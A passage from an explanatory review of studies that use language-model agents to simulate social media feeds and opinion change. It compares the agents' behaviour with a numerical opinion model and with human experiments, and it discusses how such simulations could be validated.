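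The Italian data determined who the agents were, but not how they responded to a post. Composta and colleagues had no record of how real users' opinions changed, so they compared the agents with Friedkin and Johnsen's model. Opinions tended to drift towards neutral in both, and the agents' opinions did so under every feed, network and language model tested. The agents' opinions changed in abrupt jumps, while those in Friedkin and Johnsen's model changed gradually. On this evidence, the language model added computation and noise to a result that a few lines of arithmetic could produce.

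The drift towards neutral is the opposite of what Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' agents did. Composta and colleagues connect it with earlier findings that simulated opinions settle down unless the modeller builds in cognitive biases, such as a preference for what one already believes. The prompt in the remote-work study describes such biases and tells the model not to move automatically towards neutrality. The studies also differ in topic, network and language models, so the prompt may not fully explain the difference. Even before adding a recommender, a regulator would find that the platform calms opinion in one simulation and polarises it in the other.

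Another reply is to compare how a change to the feed affects agents with how it affects people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave nearly 14,000 agents feeds of real tweets and added news posts to some of the feeds. Each extra percentage point of news in the feed raised news's share of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows by 1.33 points when the researchers added two posts, and by 1.11 when they added four. In an earlier field experiment that nudged YouTube's recommender to show people more news, each extra point raised news's share of what people watched by 1.36 points.

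The agreement is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass. If users engaged with news as often as with anything else, the figure would be 1, so even a crude model would come close. Moving news to the top of the feed had a far larger effect, but no comparable human experiment exists. Li and colleagues warn that language models may give more weight to whatever comes first in a long input, a bias unrelated to how people scroll. Finally, the outcome is engagement, so the result doesn't test the rule for changing opinions.

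### Testing the response itself

Language-model agents ease some limits. Researchers can use them to study feeds that rank posts by tone. An agent can also reply to a post without being persuaded by it, so engagement and agreement can differ. The more realistic baseline in Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' study doesn't depend on the language model, since a numerical model could use it too. Creators in their simulation still don't adapt to the feed, because the language model writes every post from the author's label alone.

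With language-model agents, the influence rule is still an assumption, and it is harder to examine. A modeller can vary ε in small steps and plot the result, but there is no natural way to vary the wording of a prompt in small steps. Engagement records that can't distinguish the effect of a user's tolerance from the effect of a filtered feed also can't show which wording is right. A more capable language model may not help, because it would probably follow the prompt, and therefore the modeller's assumptions, more closely.

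Researchers could check the rule by giving agents the same posts as the participants in an experiment and comparing the shifts at each distance. Repeating all 617 usable exchanges from the first Groningen experiment ten times would cost less than a dollar at the prices Larooij and Törnberg quote. The main expense would be new human data, which are needed because a language model may have read about any published experiment. The same problem affects forecasts of past rounds of the European Social Survey, the test on which four numerical models did no better than assuming no change. Li and colleagues rightly propose running the simulation first, recording its predictions, and then running the experiment on people.
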